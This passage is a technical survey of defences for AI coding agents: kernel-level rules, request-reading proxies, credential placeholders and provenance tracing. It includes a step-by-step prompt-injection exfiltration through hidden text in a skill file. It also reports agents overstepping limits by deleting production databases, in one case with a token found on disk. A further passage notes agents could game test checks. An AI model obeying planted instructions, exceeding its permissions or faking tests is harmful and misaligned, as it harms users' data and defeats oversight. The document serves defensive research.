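The researchers tested 19 security properties, such as whether a restricted process could pass its data to an unrestricted one, and ran each test 30 times. All 570 runs gave the expected result. Repeating a fixed test shows that the system behaves consistently, but doesn't reveal new ways round the rules. One of the 19 tests confirms a known limit on folder protection, which stops at files 32 levels down. The timed runs didn't use a language model, and nobody has yet studied whether people choose sensible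 settings.

They also ran the tests once each on a fixed version of ActPlane. It passed 9 of the 19, partly passed 4 and failed 3, while 2 were unsupported and 1 measured something ActPlane handles differently. The problems included the missing check on sends and an attempt to create a forbidden file that left an empty file behind. Since the tests come from ContractWarden's design goals and don't cover most of ActPlane's rules about order, the score is weak evidence of which system is better overall.

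On benchmarks that only read files, ContractWarden added about 12% to 13% to running time in a virtual machine and 36% to 62% on a physical one. ActPlane added 33% to 61% in the virtual machine and 137% to 179% on the physical one. These figures are far above the 1.9% for a replayed agent session, because an agent spends most of its time waiting for a model.

### Where to put the enforcement

Of the broader proposals about where to enforce agents' rules, only ActPlane's is backed by experiments. ActPlane puts the policy in the kernel and lets the agent supply the project's details in advance.

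*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* would use the kernel only as a backstop. It compares four places for a monitor: a gateway between the agent and its tools, code inside the agent, the kernel, and hooks that the vendor of a hosted agent provides. It rates the kernel as the hardest to bypass but as having the least context. Code inside the agent has access to the whole conversation, but a malicious tool may bypass it. A product that relies on kernel rules alone can't claim to conform to the specification.

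According to AARM, a specification that comes without an implementation or tests, the kernel can't judge actions in combination. ActPlane's results count against this view, since its rules caught sequences that the tool-call checks missed. But those rules worked because a model had read the project and written its details into them. For "run the tests before committing", someone can write in those details before the session. For "do not update dependencies without approval", the approval may arrive during the session, and someone with authority over the rule then has to lift it.

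*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes to link the two layers at every tool call. Before a tool runs, the design would list the files, servers and name lookups it may use, based on the agent's permissions, the tool's declared needs and the trustworthiness of the data behind the request. eBPF probes would then restrict the tool and all its child processes to that list. In the worked example, the test command could be allowed to read `.env` but not use the network, and the push could be allowed to contact the hosting service but not read `.env`. Computing the lists would still require some record of what the tests wrote, because a report containing the password would otherwise pass from the test command to the push.

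The design would also pause a process that breaks the rules. Naeem and Henry's experiment, in which a stop signal always arrived after the mount had finished, suggests that the probes need to refuse the operation itself. Zou and colleagues say they have not yet measured the system's performance and security under realistic workloads. They also count components that use a language model among the parts the system has to trust, so an attacker who misleads those components might obtain a list that allows too much.

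*AgenticOS* would permanently deny the agent general system calls such as open, connect and execve, and instead offer operations with a defined meaning, such as RunUnitTest, ApplyPatch and UploadArtifact. This would make R3 much easier to enforce, because the system itself would run the tests and record the result, so `pytest --version` could not stand in for a test run.

The hard part is RunUnitTest, because a coding agent writes the tests and they can contain any code. If that code runs with ordinary system calls somewhere on the system's side, it needs a sandbox like the ones in use today. Otherwise, the project has to give up tests that start programs or open files. The proposal describes itself as a conceptual architecture and reports no measurements, so it isn't clear how much existing software could work this way.

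## Case reports of harm through permitted network services

In the service cases that ActPlane missed, the agent changed something inside another program, where ActPlane had no hook. Local controls have even less access to a service on another company's computer. The kernel can block the deletion of a local file because it carries out the deletion itself, but when an agent deletes a remote database, makes a payment or publishes a page, the local kernel only sends bytes to a server, and the server's software determines what happens.

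R4 lets the agent push a feature branch but not change main. When the agent pushes over HTTPS, Git opens an encrypted connection to the hosting service and identifies the developer with a token. It then sends the branch's name, the identifiers of its old and new latest commits, and the compressed files. The service decrypts the message, checks what the token allows, and updates its record of the branch's latest commit. If the branch is main, this update violates R4, and it happens in the service's data centre.

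The service's own kernel couldn't enforce R4 either, because the hosting software has to update such records routinely for every customer. Only software that reads the message can apply the rule, and the developer's kernel receives just an address and encrypted bytes, which can be the same for both branches.

### An upload to an allowed address

Claude Cowork's virtual machine sends its network traffic through a proxy, which checks each destination against an egress allowlist, the list of places a sandboxed process may contact. The list has to include Anthropic's API, through which programs use the company's models, because Cowork can't work without it.

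In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released a preview of Cowork, a security company showed how to get files out through that entry. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes the attack step by step:

1. The user gives Cowork access to a folder of confidential property documents.
2. The user uploads a Word file from the internet that poses as a skill, a set of instructions for the agent. It also contains commands in white 1-point type, which the user can't see.
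3. The user asks Cowork to analyse the folder with the skill.
4. The hidden commands tell the agent to upload the largest available file to Anthropic's file-storage service, using an API key that belongs to the attacker.
5. The attacker opens the file in their own Anthropic account.

Cowork never asked the user for approval. The stolen file contained financial figures and partial social security numbers. PromptArmor ran this attack on Claude Haiku, a small model, and used the same upload route to extract customer records with the larger Opus 4.5. Both were demonstrations, and neither PromptArmor nor Anthropic reports a real theft by this route. PromptArmor also says that the researcher Johann Rehberger had already reported the weakness in Claude's chat product, and that Anthropic had acknowledged it without fixing it.

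Willison (2026) covered the attack on 14 January and later identified it as the one described in Anthropic's May account of its containment systems. Anthropic writes that "the sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated", because the proxy checked the destination, found it on the list and let the upload through.

Anthropic now suggests treating each allowlist entry as permission to use every function at that address. It had previously thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, but allowing its own API had also allowed uploads to any Anthropic customer's account. Counting one risk for each pair of readable file and permitted server therefore understates the problem, since a single server may have millions of accounts. A service can also add functions after someone has approved its address. Anthropic similarly warns that remote tools can change their behaviour at any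 time after approval.

Anthropic fixed this by adding a second proxy that intercepts traffic to its API and reads the requests. The proxy passes only requests with the session token that Anthropic issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects an attacker's key. It also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch something on the agent's behalf.

This proxy had to sit inside the virtual machine because it is clear only there that a request comes from this user's agent and should therefore have this user's token. To the server, the malicious upload looked like any customer storing a file with a valid key. The drawback is that the proxy shares a machine with the code it checks. Anthropic notes that only two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms would survive if the agent gained full control of the virtual machine, because the other four depend on the kernel inside it.

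Anthropic also takes the case as a warning about custom components, since its hypervisor and system-call filters held while its own proxy failed. But the proxy correctly applied a rule that was too broad, so testing it against that rule would not have revealed the problem. The fix also required another custom proxy, with more code than a destination check needs.

### An instruction the user typed

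In February 2026, during an internal security exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a malicious prompt. The researcher sent an email that looked like a colleague asking for help running something. Along with ordinary set-up steps, the prompt contained instructions to read the employee's AWS credentials file, encode the contents and send them to an outside server. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs.

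Anthropic's defences in the model are designed to detect actions that depart from the user's intent. In this case the user had supplied the instruction, so a classifier had nothing unusual to flag. Anthropic thinks a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same.

This weakens one remedy for R5, which is to give the monitor a record of what the user asked for. If a harness had turned this prompt into a list of permitted actions, the list would have included reading the credentials and sending them out. *AgenticOS* assumes that task declarations come from a trusted source. In the exercise, the source was a trusted employee who hadn't understood the text.

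The 24 successes show how reliably one prompt worked, but not how many employees would fall for the email. A network allowlist would have stopped this version, which sent the data to an outside server. An attacker could get past the allowlist by changing the prompt to send the data to an approved service with the attacker's own key, as in the Cowork case. A rule against reading the credentials file would stop both versions.

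### Deletions with valid credentials

In spring 2026 an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a customer of the hosting company Railway. According to founder Jer Crane's account, reported in Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the Cursor agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential problem during a routine task and searched local files for another way to get access. It found a Railway token and used it to delete the storage volume that held the database.

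Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Nobody had told the agent to delete anything, but its request had a valid token, so Railway's API carried it out as it would for a deployment script. Users could undo a volume deletion made in Railway's dashboard for 48 hours, but the API deleted volumes immediately.

Crane and Railway agree that the token was too powerful. Crane wrote (copy on Readwise) that his company had created it only to add and remove domain names, and that nothing warned them it could also delete volumes. Abdelwahab confirms that the token covered the whole account and concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the narrower options obvious. Crane also wrote that Railway keeps a volume's backups in the volume itself, but according to Abdelwahab, Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and the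 deletion had made the backups look unavailable. Railway recovered the data.

Kernel rules could have helped at two points. If the token was outside the project folder, a rule confining reads to that folder would have kept the agent from finding it. The agent also sent its request with a command that had "volumeDelete" in its arguments, so a check on execve could have matched it. If the agent had put the request in a script, the word would have left the machine only inside encrypted traffic.

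On 1 May, Railway (2026) announced that deletions through the API could now also be undone for 48 hours. This resembles a sandbox that holds back file deletions for review, but it covers every client because the service itself does it. The undo applies only to deleted volumes, so it wouldn't help if an agent logged in to the database and dropped every table, which leaves the volume in place.

Two cases come second-hand from @IT's *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」 AIエージェント“6つの暴走”と、人間の承認を増やしても防げない理由*. In one, an agent on the coding platform Replit wiped a production database and destroyed more than 1,200 records. The user had told it eleven times not to change anything, but it chose to recreate the tables as the cleanest fix. In the other, Amazon's coding agent Kiro, which had an engineer's broad permissions, was supposed to fix a minor bug but deleted the production environment to rebuild it. This took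 a cost-reporting service in one Chinese region offline for 13 hours. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, reports that Claude Opus 5 destroyed a production database it had mistaken for a test one, and that backups restored only part of the data.

One report on Railway's own forum, *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, is harder to assess. In it, the user johanstivenrengifo complains that Railway's built-in agent deleted the database and its disk when asked to analyse a connection error. Abdelwahab, however, writes that this agent stages every destructive operation for the user to review. The user may have approved a staged change without understanding it, the feature may be newer than the incident, or one of the accounts may be wrong. The thread has no public reply from Railway and no log.

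### How often this happens

These cases show that such failures can happen and which permissions allowed them. They don't show how often the failures happen, because nobody has counted the sessions in which agents used the same kinds of permission without trouble. People also publish dramatic losses more readily than small ones.

Data leaks are probably more under-reported than deletions. An owner soon notices a missing database, but when an agent sends data out through a permitted service, the log shows only a successful, authorised call, as Anthropic points out.

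@IT reports an Anthropic experiment with 1,053 testers on how well people catch harmful actions. In each session, one approval prompt showed an obviously dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers stopped it in 13.6% of cases, while Claude Code's automatic mode blocked 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. These figures don't measure how often agents propose such commands.

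@IT also cites Anthropic's analysis of usage data on serious harm that users hadn't asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database. The share was 6.3% with manual approval and 2.4% with the automatic mode. The denominator is unclear, so these figures are better read as a comparison of the two modes than as accident rates.

### Proxies that read the request

Wang and Zheng's Sandlock can filter web requests by more than their destination address, using a local proxy that checks each request's method (such as GET for reading or POST for sending), host name and path.

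The proxy has to decrypt an encrypted request to read it. It impersonates the real service with a certificate that the sandbox trusts, checks the request, then encrypts it again and sends it on. Wang and Zheng make decryption optional because the sandboxed programs have to accept the extra certificate. Some programs accept only certificates they already know, so they fail behind such a proxy. Without decryption, Sandlock can filter encrypted traffic only by destination.

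Method and path separate the harmful requests in this section from harmless ones less well than one might expect.

| Request | Method and path | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| Push a feature branch | `POST /team/app.git/git-receive-pack` | branch name in the body |
| Push to main | `POST /team/app.git/git-receive-pack` | branch name in the body |
| Read a Railway project's settings | `POST /graphql/v2` | operation in the body |
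| Delete a Railway volume | `POST /graphql/v2` | operation in the body |
| Store a file in the user's own Anthropic account | `POST /v1/files` | key in a header |
| Store it in an attacker's account | `POST /v1/files` | key in a header |

A rule on method and path can allow downloads from the hosting service and refuse all pushes, because Git uses different paths for the two. To enforce R4, the proxy must also parse Git's protocol and read the branch name from the request body. A web proxy can't parse Git traffic sent over SSH, so the sandbox must either refuse SSH or leave the hosting service to enforce R4. A script could also change main through the service's web interface, which uses other paths and formats.

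IronCurtain avoids parsing raw requests by giving the agent typed functions, such as one that sends an email to a named recipient. The agent writes code that can only call these functions, so a rule can check whether the recipient is among the user's contacts. But someone has to write such functions for every service the agent needs, and a rule about the recipient doesn't check the email's text.

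A permitted request can be harmful in any of these designs. If a test report containing the password gets into a commit, pushing that commit to a feature branch satisfies R4 but breaks R2. A proxy could unpack the files and search for the password, but it would miss a copy that the agent had reversed or encoded. Sandlock can undo changes to files but not requests it has already sent. Wang and Zheng suggest holding requests back until the harness accepts the work. This suits one-way messages better than pushes, because Git waits for a response to a push.

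### Keeping real credentials away from the agent

With placeholder credentials, the agent holds a meaningless string instead of a key, and a proxy outside the sandbox swaps in the real key when a request leaves for an approved service. Help Net Security's *Nono* describes an open-source sandbox that works this way. Nono takes the key from secure storage, such as the operating system's password store, and ends each tool's authority when its call finishes.

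Placeholders make it much harder to steal a key, because an agent that prints or uploads everything it can read gives away only the placeholders. They don't prevent misuse, because the proxy would add the real key to any request, including one to delete a volume. They also wouldn't have stopped the Cowork attack on their own, because the attacker supplied a working key. To block that attack, the proxy also has to reject keys it didn't issue, as Anthropic's does.

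Placeholders also work only where the proxy can replace them with the real credentials. The developer blog Arrange Act Assert reports that in Docker's agent sandboxes, a proxy outside the sandbox adds most keys, but the login for an image registry goes into a file the agent can read. For SSH, the private key stays on the host, which signs on request, so the agent can use the key but not copy it. The database password in the worked example is a harder case. Many databases check a password through a calculation on both sides and never receive the password itself, so a proxy can't simply replace a placeholder in the traffic.

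Narrow tokens limit misuse because the service rejects requests outside the token's scope. Railway offers tokens for a whole account, a workspace, or a single project and environment. A token for the test environment could not have deleted PocketOS's production volume. For R4, a token limited to one repository helps less. GitHub, for example, doesn't grant write permission by branch, so the developer needs a separate branch rule for main that the agent's token cannot override.

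Scopes can also be too coarse within one service. AWS introduces its tool TOLAP with the example of an agent querying a clinical database. Every check confirms that the agent may call the database tool, but none determines which patients' records it may read. TOLAP is meant to add control over individual records.

### Strands Box

Even a token with narrow permissions can't make a push depend on an earlier test run. In August 2026, AWS released Dogwood, a policy language for agents' tool calls. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) explains that AWS's earlier language, Cedar, evaluates each request separately, while a Dogwood rule can refer to the agent's earlier actions.

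Strands Box, available as a preview in October 2026, applies Dogwood rules to a whole coding agent on a Mac. Seatbelt, the macOS sandbox, confines the agent. According to Help Net Security's *Strands Box*, shell commands, Python code, calls to MCP servers and network traffic each pass through a separate checkpoint, where the policy engine refuses anything no rule permits. All four checkpoints write to one history, so a rule can block web requests after the agent reads a customer-data folder, whether it used a shell command or a Python script. The network gateway also replaces placeholder keys with real ones.

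One AWS example limits an agent to three Slack messages in ten minutes. The fourth message fails with an error that identifies the rule, so the agent can wait. In the ActPlane experiments, agents complied far more often when a refusal included an explanation.

Strands Agents' *The Strands toolkit* gives a rule that refuses `git push` unless `npm test`, which runs a JavaScript project's tests, has succeeded within the past hour. The rule resembles R3 and R4 but enforces neither. An edit doesn't cancel an earlier success, so the agent could run the tests, edit the code and push the untested version ten minutes later. The rule also applies to every branch. The project defines `npm test` in a file that a coding agent can usually edit, so the agent could replace the tests with a command that always succeeds.

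Strands Box's history also omits reads and writes of files that the user lets the agent access directly. Seatbelt enforces those grants, but the reads and writes don't reach the policy engine. A project's tests are ordinary programs, so they would probably need direct access to `.env`. The engine would then have no record of the read, and a rule against uploads after reading `.env` would never take effect. A rule that cancels a test result after an edit would likewise miss edits to directly granted source files.

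Marc Brooker of AWS acknowledges that Strands Box adds code that users have to trust, including two interpreters and the software that intercepts network traffic. He also acknowledges that a bug in this code could let an agent bypass the policy. AWS wrote the code in Rust, which prevents many memory errors, and tested it heavily. Strands Box still does poorly on Anderson's third condition, that a monitor should be small enough to verify completely. Brooker also concedes that the policies can be hard to read and write, and suggests having coding agents write them. The developer then has to check a model-written rule in an unfamiliar language.

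### Testing one layer and two

In July 2026, Red Hat ran the same coding agent in three set-ups to test how a virtual machine and a request-checking proxy complement each other. The first used Kata, which gives a container its own small virtual machine. The second used NVIDIA's OpenShell, which combines Landlock, seccomp and a network proxy. The third ran OpenShell inside Kata.

In the first attack, a command read the process's environment variables, which can include API keys, and sent them to a listening server. The idea came from a malicious instruction hidden in a code change, but Red Hat ran the command directly, assuming a model would sometimes obey such an instruction. The second attack used Copy Fail, a flaw in the kernel's cryptographic code that lets a program change the kernel's cached copy of a file it only has permission to read. To check whether the change had spread beyond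 the container, Red Hat started a new container from the same image and looked for the altered file.

| Attack | Virtual machine only | OpenShell only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send environment variables to a server | data leaked | blocked | blocked |
| Change a file in another container | blocked | succeeded | blocked |

The leaked data left the virtual machine like any other traffic. OpenShell's protections run on the kernel that had the flaw, so they couldn't contain it. Red Hat sells the virtual-machine product in the test, but these mechanisms explain the results well enough.

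The conclusion about OpenShell is less certain for other filters. Red Hat argues that blocking the kernel's cryptographic sockets with seccomp would break other software, but Docker began blocking them by default in 2026. A stricter filter might therefore have stopped the second attack without a virtual machine.

The first attack was easy for a proxy to stop because OpenShell's policy allowed only one destination, the server running the model, and not the listening server. An agent that has to push code needs at least one more allowed destination, a service where an attacker can also open an account. Red Hat didn't test uploading files to an attacker's account on an allowed service, the method PromptArmor used to get files out of Cowork.

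## Recording system events and tracing them to agent decisions

After an upload or deletion that no rule stopped, someone has to find out what the agent did and what led to it. The events that a kernel monitor checks are also good evidence for this, and several systems record them as a graph that investigators can search.

### Building and searching the graph

A provenance graph has a node for each process, file and connection, and an edge for each interaction between them. CamFlow, which Pasquier, Moyer and colleagues present in *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* (2017), records such a graph for a whole Linux machine from start-up to shutdown. It distinguishes 24 types of node and 39 types of edge, such as reading, writing, sending and creating a process.

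CamFlow collects most events at LSM hooks, so a program can't falsify the record by changing an argument in memory, which is how Watson made sudo log the wrong command. CamFlow runs after the other security modules, so it doesn't record accesses that they refuse. LSM had no suitable hook for outgoing packets, so CamFlow records them through NetFilter, the kernel's packet-filtering framework. Linux's developers designed the LSM hooks for access control, and other researchers found that the hooks miss some flows of information. Later versions of CamFlow include a kernel patch that adds hooks for those flows.

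When a failing test's report carries the password from `.env` into a push, a simplified graph of the session, with the events numbered in order, looks like this:

```
.env --1--> pytest --2--> report.txt (version 1) --3--> git commit
git commit --4--> commit files --6--> git push --7--> connection

report.txt (version 1) -----> report.txt (version 2) <--5-- script
```

An investigator searches backwards from the connection, finding every event that sent information into it, then every earlier event that sent information into those sources, and so on. Event 7 leads to `git push`, event 6 to the commit files, and events 4, 3, 2 and 1 back to `.env`. Event 5 also changed the report, but only after Git had read it, so the search leaves it out. CamFlow keeps this order by creating a new version of a node when information flows into it. Without versions, a process that read a file and then wrote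 to it would form a loop with the file, each depending on the other.

A forward search from `.env` lists everything the password may have reached, which helps the developer find leaked copies.

Both searches show only where the password could have gone. CamFlow doesn't follow individual bytes, so the graph would be the same if the report contained just the name of the failing test.

### From BackTracker to CamQuery

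Samuel King and Peter Chen's BackTracker, presented in 2003, used this kind of backward search to investigate break-ins. It traced logged events from a suspicious file or process back to the attacker's possible entry point. Most later systems improved how the kernel captures events.

PASS recorded activity in the kernel's file-system layer, and its second version let programs add their own records. PASS changed 87 existing kernel files, which made it very hard to maintain. The second version, which also moved PASS to a newer kernel, took more than two years. Hi-Fi was the first to use LSM hooks, which gave better assurance that it missed nothing, but it couldn't run beside SELinux or AppArmor. Linux Provenance Modules (LPM) removed that restriction and protected the record better against tampering. CamFlow changes only nine existing kernel files, and its developers moved it across several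 kernel versions with a few hours' work. It can also limit the record to chosen programs or files. Two of its developers had worked on PASS and LPM, so they knew those systems' problems well, but they also had an interest in how CamFlow compared with them.

LPM's developers also used the graph to stop leaks by searching a message's ancestors for sensitive data before each network transmission. A search took about 21 milliseconds on a graph with 6.5 million nodes, and larger graphs took longer to search.

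*Runtime Analysis of Whole-System Provenance* (Pasquier, Han and colleagues, 2018) presents CamQuery, an extension of CamFlow. CamQuery avoids the search by passing a label along each edge as the kernel creates it, much as ActPlane does. In the example, a label on `.env` reaches `git push` at event 6, and the kernel can refuse event 7 after a single check. The rule takes about 40 lines of C. A short read took 0.36 microseconds with the rule loaded, 0.35 with recording alone and 0.22 on an unmodified kernel. A rule must run inside the kernel to refuse an event. In an ordinary process, it may receive the event too late and can only raise an alarm.

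The table shows how much each system slowed two standard tests. One compiles the Linux kernel, and the other, Postmark, imitates a mail server that handles many small files.

| System | Kernel build | Postmark |
|---|---|---|
| PASS | 15.6% | 11.5% |
| LPM | 2.7% | 7.5% |
| CamFlow, recording everything | 2% | 11% |
| CamQuery with the rule against leaks | 4% | 15% |

Each team measured its own system, on different hardware and kernels, so small differences between the rows mean little. The build slows down less than Postmark because a compiler spends most of its time computing, whereas Postmark spends 85% of its time in the kernel. A coding agent's work is probably closer to the build. But one build produced over 25 million graph edges, and storing them is a serious burden. Postmark slowed by 78% when Pasquier and colleagues had the kernel sign the graph as it grew so that an auditor could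 detect tampering.

### Dependency explosion

These systems assume that anything a process has read may influence anything it writes later. This works well for a command that reads two files and exits. But if a web server handles 1,000 requests in turn and reads a different file for each, its tenth response appears to depend on the first ten files, and its last on all 1,000. The graph implies 500,500 dependencies, of which only 1,000 are real. Researchers call this dependency explosion.

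BEEP, a system from 2013, addresses this problem by dividing a long-running process into units, such as one pass through the loop that handles requests. The backward search then follows only the unit that produced the output, which in this example would leave exactly the 1,000 real dependencies. Other methods follow data inside the program, for instance by rewriting its compiled code. CamFlow also has an option with less overhead for programs that already keep a log. The program writes its log to a special file, and CamFlow attaches each line to the version of the process that wrote it, so an investigator can see which request the process was handling.

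An agent harness is a long-lived process with many inputs. Suppose that before the agent deletes a file, the harness has read the user's request, 30 project files, 4 web pages and the output of 12 commands. A backward search from the deletion leads to a shell, then to the harness, and from there to all 47 inputs. If one of the web pages contained a hidden instruction, the graph gives no reason to suspect it more than the other 46.

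Dividing the session into units helps less than it does for a web server, whose requests are independent. A harness normally sends the earlier conversation back to the model on every turn, so a web page from turn 3 can influence a deletion in turn 40. Some of the extra dependencies are real, and dividing the process more finely would not remove them. Splitting the session wherever the user starts an unrelated task would still help if the harness also cleared the conversation.

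*Agent-Sentry* (2026) works inside the harness and records events in finer detail. For each argument of each tool call, it records whether the value came from the user's prompt or from earlier tool calls, and which ones. It also counts how many untrusted retrievals in a row led to the value, and it treats a value of unknown origin as hostile. In the worked example, this could distinguish a file name that the developer typed from one that a web page supplied. It is less useful when the developer mentioned the file and the web page suggested deleting it, because the suggestion isn't a tool-call argument.

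### Reading model traffic before encryption

The kernel graph also doesn't contain the model's prompts or responses, because the harness encrypts that traffic. AgentSight reads the text inside the harness's process by attaching eBPF programs to SSL_write and SSL_read, the functions in common encryption libraries that take in text before encryption and return it after decryption. Other eBPF programs record processes, files and connections. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (2026) compares capture methods and rates only eBPF as fully satisfying its criteria of efficiency, visibility and safety.

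AgentSight uses three clues to match a model response to the events that follow:

- **Ancestry:** the process descends from the agent.
- **Time:** the event happens within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after the response.
- **Content:** a file name, address or command from the response appears in the system call's arguments.

Suppose a response contains the command `rm src/old_login.py`, and 50 milliseconds later a descendant of the harness removes that file. Ancestry, timing and the file's name all connect the deletion to the response. Suppose instead that the response only asks for a build, and two minutes later the build script removes every file that matches a pattern, including that one. Ancestry still connects the deletion to the agent, but the deletion falls outside the time window and the file's name never appeared in the response. An investigator would have to find the build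 script and work out who wrote it.

Zheng and colleagues tested AgentSight on an agent that was building a C project. The project's README led the agent to a web page with a hidden instruction, and the agent sent the system's list of user accounts to a server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and a second model that read the trace identified the attack. Recording slowed three coding tasks by 0.4% to 4.9%. Zheng and colleagues support their method of matching events to agent decisions with three case studies and give no error rate.

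Ancestry also fails when the harm comes from a process the agent didn't start. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that writes a malicious script and schedules it with cron. An hour later, cron runs the script, which connects to the attacker. The new process descends from cron, and the agent may have exited long before.

AgentLoupe also captures traffic before encryption, but it attaches a label to the process when a model interaction begins. The label passes to child processes, to files they write, and to any process that later opens or executes those files. In the test, cron's shell acquired the label from the script, and the record led back to the model interaction that had produced the script. A second test connected two sessions. In the first, the agent wrote a malicious instruction into AGENTS.md, and in the second, a new agent read the file and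 followed the instruction.

To limit dependency explosion, AgentLoupe starts a new label with each independent prompt, and a guard stops an older label from replacing a newer one. It records each break between labels as a link between chains, so an investigator can still trace a later session back to an earlier one. The resulting graph is easier to read than one in which everything shares a label, but the investigator has to decide which links matter.

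*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tracks only processes and ordinary files and doesn't capture model traffic. A mark spreads from the agent to whatever it writes and to whatever later reads those files. In their test, an agent's script wrote a file and renamed it, and an unrelated monitoring script then started a program that read it. The agent's application log no longer showed the connection to the agent at that point, but Agent-Warden still did. Agent-Warden also marks a process's parent when the marked process exits, so the monitoring script became marked when the program it had started exited. Anything that script writes afterwards counts as influenced by the agent, which is a small dependency explosion. *ContractWarden*, from the same research group, doesn't pass restrictions to a parent. In that system, a wrong label would block legitimate work instead of just lengthening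 a report.

| System | How it links an event to the agent | Slowdown | Evidence that the links are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSight | ancestry, time and content | 0.4–4.9% | three case studies |
| AgentLoupe | labels on processes, files and connections | 4.5–8.0% | two case studies |
| Agent-Warden | a mark on processes and files, with no model traffic | 0.2–3.5% | one scenario, correct in all 30 runs of each set-up |

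The first two slowdowns come from coding tasks with Claude Code and the third from a synthetic workload. Bao and colleagues also measured AgentSight on their own tasks and found a slowdown of 1.7% to 4.5%. AgentLoupe's higher overhead comes mostly from passing labels along.

None of the three systems has a measured error rate. Bao and colleagues state that AgentLoupe's rates of false and missing links are unknown. They also argue from AgentSight's design that it would miss both of their attacks, which is plausible, but they leave a direct comparison to future work. Cui and colleagues repeated a scenario whose correct graph they knew in advance, so their 30 successes show only that the system is consistent on that scenario. Measuring an error rate would require many varied sessions in which the experimenters know which response caused each event.

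*Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) proposes that the harness pass an identifier into every tool process and its logs, which would make matching events to decisions unnecessary. This would be very accurate for cooperative programs, but a hijacked script could drop or forge the identifier, so the system would still need kernel labels to check it.

All these systems miss some activity. Agent-Warden misses io_uring requests, memory-mapped files and pipes, and its marks on files disappear when the machine restarts or the kernel drops a file's record from memory. Probes on encryption functions reveal only traffic that passes through those functions. For R4, a probe could in principle read the branch name before Git encrypts it, but Git on Debian has normally used GnuTLS, which AgentSight's probes don't target. A malicious program can also bring its own encryption code, in which case the kernel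 records the connection but not the unencrypted text.

Captured model traffic also needs protection because it contains every secret that the harness sent to the model. Both AgentSight and AgentLoupe pass their traces to a second model for analysis. If that model runs on a vendor's server, the analysis can break R2. The second model may also read an attacker's instructions in the trace. Anthropic had a similar problem after its phishing exercise, when someone shared the working prompt in Slack and a colleague pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The team added marker text to detect whether an agent picked it up.

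### What happened and why

A good record can show that a process removed a file, that the harness started the process, and that a model response containing the command came just before. If the record includes model traffic, it also contains the user's request, which is missing from kernel events alone. This makes R5 much easier to audit, because someone can compare the deletion with the request and find that the developer named a different file. If the request was to "clean up the login module", a person still has to judge whether it covered this file.

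The harness keeps its own transcript of the session, but this is weaker evidence than a record of system events. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which compares coding agents to operating systems, points out that the program being audited writes the transcript. An agent running with permission checks bypassed could rewrite it, and the harness trusted the altered version when it resumed the session. The transcript also leaves out most of the detail. According to Sysdig, a security company quoted in Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents*, the kernel runs about seven processes for every action in an agent's log. Sysdig sells kernel monitoring and does not explain how it got the figure, but a single test command can easily start that many.

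Even a complete record doesn't show why the model asked for the deletion, because any of the harness's 47 inputs may have influenced the response. The correct answer can also depend on what an auditor asks about the action. In an example from *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026), an agent acts on a reservation. A policy the agent had read explains why it chose the tool, but the reservation number came from elsewhere in the session.

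Many models write out some reasoning before they act, which gives auditors partial evidence of why an agent took an action. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic analysis of the agent OpenClaw, uses these traces as one clue among several, for example by checking whether the reasoning cited a user's message. It then classifies each action as directly instructed, derived from an ambiguous instruction, started by the agent itself, or indeterminate. The paper treats this classification as interpretation. It cautions that the traces reveal only part of the model's reasoning, and that because the model's choices vary from run to run, even a complete set of inputs doesn't guarantee a unique explanation.

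An agent's written explanation may also omit what caused its action. In experiments, language models sometimes changed their answer because of a planted hint and left the hint out of their written reasoning. If an agent writes that it deleted a file "because the user asked for a cleanup", the request played some part in producing that text, but a web page the agent had read could still have caused the deletion. The page could even have contained instructions to give that reason.

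Rerunning the session with and without one of the inputs is a better test. If the agent deletes the file in 22 of 25 reruns with the web page and in 1 of 25 without it, the page very probably contributed. Testing one input this way takes 50 runs and requires the same model version and a copy of the project as it was when the session began. The reruns measure what the model tends to do, so they can make an explanation of the original session likely but can't prove it.

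Investigators increasingly use models to read long logs, which adds another source of error. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on 64 cases taken from the logs of a simulated banking agent. It counted a finding as supported only if it rested on a preserved record, since a model can guess the right value. Both models did better when the logs explicitly linked each identifier to its record, but renaming the identifiers did not consistently help. For the deletion, this means keeping the links between the file's removal, the process and the model response, so that someone else can check the finding.

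### Agents in virtual machines

All of these methods depend on recording events in the kernel that handles them. Claude Cowork's virtual machine has its own kernel, and corporate security teams considering the product asked Anthropic why their monitoring software couldn't look inside. The isolation that protects the user's computer also makes the whole virtual machine appear to host software as one opaque process. A provenance graph from the host would show that this process read the mounted folder and sent data to the network. Every connection would then seem to depend on every file the process had read, an extreme case of dependency explosion, and an investigator couldn't tell which files were actually involved.

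Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs from Cowork after the fact, but acknowledges that this doesn't replace live monitoring. A company could also run a recorder inside the virtual machine. CamFlow can join graphs from two machines by matching the header fields of the packets they exchange, provided both machines record them. But an agent that takes control of the virtual machine's kernel could switch off the recorder or forge its output. The recorder should therefore send each event out of the virtual machine immediately, so that the agent can't alter records made before it took control.

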